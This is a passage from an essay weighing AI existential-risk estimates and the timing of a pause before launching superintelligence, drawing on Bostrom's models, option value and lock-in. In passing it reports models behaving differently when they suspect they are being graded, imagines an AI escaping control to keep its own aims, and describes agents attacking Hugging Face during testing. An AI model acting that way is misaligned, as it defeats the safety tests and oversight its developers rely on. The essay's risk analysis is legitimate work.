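How much weight a risk deserves also depends on what counts as a disaster. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad", but a future can be bad without anyone dying. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. In that study, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, such as the one caused by Hurricane Katrina,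 could count as a catastrophe.

Even professional forecasters can misinterpret the answers to their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report, first presented the average answer, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. It was corrected after readers complained.

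The other big influence is who replies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Their median answer before the event began was about 50 per cent. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about extinction than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI, since people tend to join fields they think have promise.

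Expert opinion doesn't settle how large the risk is. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled at machine learning but know little about the central ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)*, drawing on that survey, describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The people who know most about the danger have often chosen to study it because it already worried them, so neither camp is neutral.

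Answers from AI systems vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same writing, which probably includes news reports about the surveys.

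These figures need care when used to make decisions. Some forecasters give low numbers because they expect governments to step in, as one of Hanania's readers points out, so their forecasts are not a reason for governments to stay out. Most of the questions also cover futures in which AI never becomes much cleverer than people. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, only a superintelligence could cause one, and there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds a superintelligence. Then the risk if somebody does build it is 20 per cent, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to go ahead.

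### When does it matter that a choice can't be undone?

Nobody can go back to being a child, but growing up is good for nearly everyone. So permanence alone is not an objection to a singularity, and if life afterwards were wonderful, we would want it to last.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when permanence counts against a choice. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if people will later learn more about what the area is worth, developing it now has a hidden drawback, because it gives up the chance to act on what they learn. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

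Suppose a company can build a dam that would flood a valley. If the valley contains nothing special, the dam is worth £100 million. If it contains a rare plant that would have led to an important drug, the dam does £80 million more harm than good. The two are equally likely, so building now is worth £10 million on average. But a year-long survey would show whether the plant is there, and waiting for it would cost £5 million in lost electricity. If the company waits, half the time it builds and gains £95 million, and half the time it leaves the valley alone and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth £47.5 million on average, nearly five times as much as building now.

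Changing either of two facts in this example would make it better to build immediately. If the survey couldn't find the plant, waiting would only waste £5 million. If the company could drain the valley later and bring the plant back at no cost, it could undo a mistake, so building now would be worth £50 million. Waiting is better only when the step is permanent and the company could learn something during the delay that would change its decision.

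Children have adults to learn from, so they would gain little by postponing growing up. Postponing a singularity could be more useful because there is far more to find out beforehand, but only if people study the machines during the pause.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes a simple model of learning from safety tests. The developers don't know whether their system has a 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the seven possibilities are equally likely, the average risk is 50 per cent. The system then takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its true risk. On these assumptions, one pass lowers the average to about 20 per cent and one failure raises it to about 80. A test this informative would justify a fairly long wait.

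Tests may not reveal whether a real system is dangerous, because some models already behave differently when they think they are being graded. If a dangerous system can pass as easily as a safe one, developers learn nothing from a pass and have no reason to wait for the result. The option value of a delay therefore depends on having tests that a clever machine can't recognize as tests.

People may also have some time to correct mistakes after the most important machines arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 50 per cent chance that it comes less than ten years after AI can do 90 per cent of office work and similar jobs, and a 25 per cent chance that it comes in less than three. He calls the numbers "hand-wavey", but they are a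 reason not to treat the arrival of these machines as a single irreversible moment. Many of the early steps could be reversible, though people might not notice when they had taken the last reversible one.

### Could values become fixed for good?

A singularity could be irreversible even if everyone survived. In *Persistent Path Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, William MacAskill argues that decisions made this century could lock in outcomes, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts.

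The obvious objection is that people have often tried to lock in the future and nearly always failed. The first emperor of China expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it collapsed within a few years of his death. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years. Anyone in 1940 who expected fascism or Soviet communism to rule for ever was wrong.

MacAskill replies that such attempts failed for reasons that advanced AI could remove. Rulers die and their heirs have different aims, but a government could give an AI a detailed statement of its aims, keep many copies of the AI in different places, and compare them regularly to correct any errors. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse to obey, but machines doing the same jobs might not refuse. Foreign armies have brought down many regimes, but a state that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Technology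 might also stop advancing once there was little left to invent, which would remove another source of upheaval.

This is a good argument that lock-in could happen, but a less convincing one that it is likely. Somebody would first have to gain almost complete power and then build machines that kept exactly the intended aims for centuries. Developers can't yet do that reliably for a single model. This is only partly reassuring, because a machine that escaped their control might preserve its own aims instead.

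Milder kinds of lock-in can happen without AI. Since 1789 every American state has had the same number of senators, regardless of its population. The constitution says that no state can lose its equal share without its own consent, so the small states can keep the rule for ever. The rule was a bargain to get the constitution adopted, and it still shapes American politics. Rules about who controls AI, or whether machines may vote, could last in the same way because those who gained from them early on could protect them.

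Fear of lock-in is often a reason to go slowly, but a delay can also become permanent. Bostrom worries that a pause meant to be short could become a permanent ban. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to wait another minute before getting into cold water. If superintelligence would have been very good for people, never building it would also be an irreversible loss.

### Bostrom's two answers about waiting

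Bostrom has written two papers on what is lost through delay, and they have opposing implications. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who could ever live. If people settled the nearby galaxies, so many could live there that each second of delay loses more than a hundred trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades wastes only a minute fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction wastes all of them.

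He calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If a good future would last a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose 1 per cent of it, and removing a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would save the same amount on average. But if civilisation could expect only another 10,000 years even after a safe singularity, the same reduction in risk would be worth a delay of only a century.

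Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building one to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them anyway. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for little benefit.

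In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 more years on average. With a superintelligence's help they could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds, who die so rarely that they would live for about 1,400 years on average at the same death rate. Launching at once gives people a longer life on average if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

where $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true whenever $x$ is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom presents this as a first step and not as a recommendation. One reason is that most people don't value extra years in this way. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or killed them on the spot. His later models allow for this, and for the possibility that waiting makes the launch safer.

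The comparison with surgery works for an individual. Every person now alive is going to die, and for many of them a cure for ageing would be worth a serious risk. But humanity as a group doesn't have a fatal disease, because new people replace those who die. A patient who dies in surgery may leave children behind, whereas a singularity that went wrong could kill the children too. Patients also choose for themselves whether to have an operation, usually with a surgeon who has done it before, but a singularity could put people at risk without their consent, and nobody has experience of one.

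*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* annoyed many people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz called it "highly disappointing" in *AI #156 Part 2*, under the heading "A Very Bad Paper". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence. He finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader in the paper's online discussion predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison in favour of going faster and forget how much the calculation leaves out.

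Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse this way of judging. He thinks the interests of people now alive may be one part of a more complicated view, and that what this part implies is worth working out. In his introduction to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but left them out because the paper was already so long. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means nobody should treat the paper's results as advice about what to do.

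### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a superintelligence launched today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise save everyone from ageing and disease. If developers launch it now, each person alive today has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If they wait a year, about 0.75 per cent of those people will die first, at today's death rate. To make up for those deaths, the risk has to fall by more than about 0.6 percentage points (0.8 times 0.75). A year of safety work would therefore be worth it if it cut the risk to 19 per cent, but not if it cut it only to 19.7.

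This threshold doesn't change much with the size of the risk. It is about 0.7 points when the risk is 10 per cent and about 0.4 when it is 50 per cent. So people who disagree about whether the risk is 10 or 50 per cent could still agree about a delay, if they agreed about how much safer it would make the launch. The surveys cover estimates of the risk, but not of how much a delay would reduce it.

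The death rate matters a great deal. Bostrom gives a formula for the best time to wait:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk today and $r$ is how fast safety work reduces it. The death rate is $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after a successful one. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Bostrom sets $m_0$ at 2.5 per cent a year, because at that constant rate people live 40 more years on average. The best wait is then about eight months.

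But people now alive don't die at a constant rate. Most are fairly young and will die decades from now, so the present rate is only about 0.75 per cent a year. With that rate, the same formula gives a best wait of about eleven years, though it would be somewhat shorter in reality because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's model therefore makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. Even if we consider only people now alive, a delay of several years can be worthwhile.

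How long it is best to wait also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying within a year, so a year's wait is good for her only if it cuts the risk by about eight percentage points. For a healthy ten-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in that year is about one in ten thousand, a cut of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. Bostrom infers that old and sick people generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. He accepts that many grandparents would want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but notes that grandchildren also love their grandparents.

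Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If what matters most is whether humanity has a long future, ordinary deaths during the delay hardly affect the calculation, because other people will be born. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder (2021) analyses this case in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In Bostrom's summary of the result, it is best to wait until the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the background danger.

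Ord's estimates imply that dangers other than AI have about a 7 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, or roughly 0.08 per cent a year. If that figure replaces the death rate, a year's wait is worthwhile when it cuts the 20 per cent risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points, a tenth of the cut needed when only people now alive count. The table shows the best length of wait under different assumptions, with the risk still starting at 20 per cent and falling by a tenth each year. In two rows, the delay itself adds a 0.5 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, a figure chosen only for illustration.

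| Whose interests count? | Yearly danger while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive, with today's death rate | 0.75% | 11 years | 6% |
| The same, if delay is dangerous | 1.25% | 7 years | 10% |
| Future generations too | 0.08% | 31 years | 0.8% |
| The same, if delay is dangerous | 0.58% | 13 years | 5% |

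The results depend most on the assumed speed of safety research. If the risk fell by only a hundredth of its current level each year, waiting a year would cut it by just 0.2 percentage points. Launching at once would then be best for people now alive, but if future generations were included, the best wait would be about a century. Very rapid progress also makes the best wait short, because the risk soon becomes small. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and the last row of the table is an example. He adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks, which is worrying if they control the launch.

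### What if the delay is dangerous?

The table assumes that the dangers of delay do a fixed amount of harm each year, but a badly managed pause could also make the eventual launch riskier. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, it might move from companies to armies. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended, leaving people no time to adjust. And the authorities might need so much power to enforce a worldwide ban that they became a danger themselves. If waiting raises the risk at launch, it is a mistake whether or not future generations count.

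The case for a pause depends heavily on what kind it is. A company that is ahead of its rivals could use its lead to do extra safety work. Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are at most a few months ahead. A government can order a longer pause, and an international agreement can stop rivals from overtaking, but both are harder to end once they are no longer useful.

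Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Safety researchers today have to guess what a superintelligence will be like. Once a system exists that could become one, they can study it and use it to help them, so he expects their work in the first few weeks or months after that to make a launch much safer. His approach, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop the technology quickly and pause just before using it widely, usually for months or a few years.

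His plan assumes that a system is fairly safe until somebody decides to launch it. But OpenAI was only testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. A more capable system might also attack during the pause, while researchers were still deciding whether it was safe.
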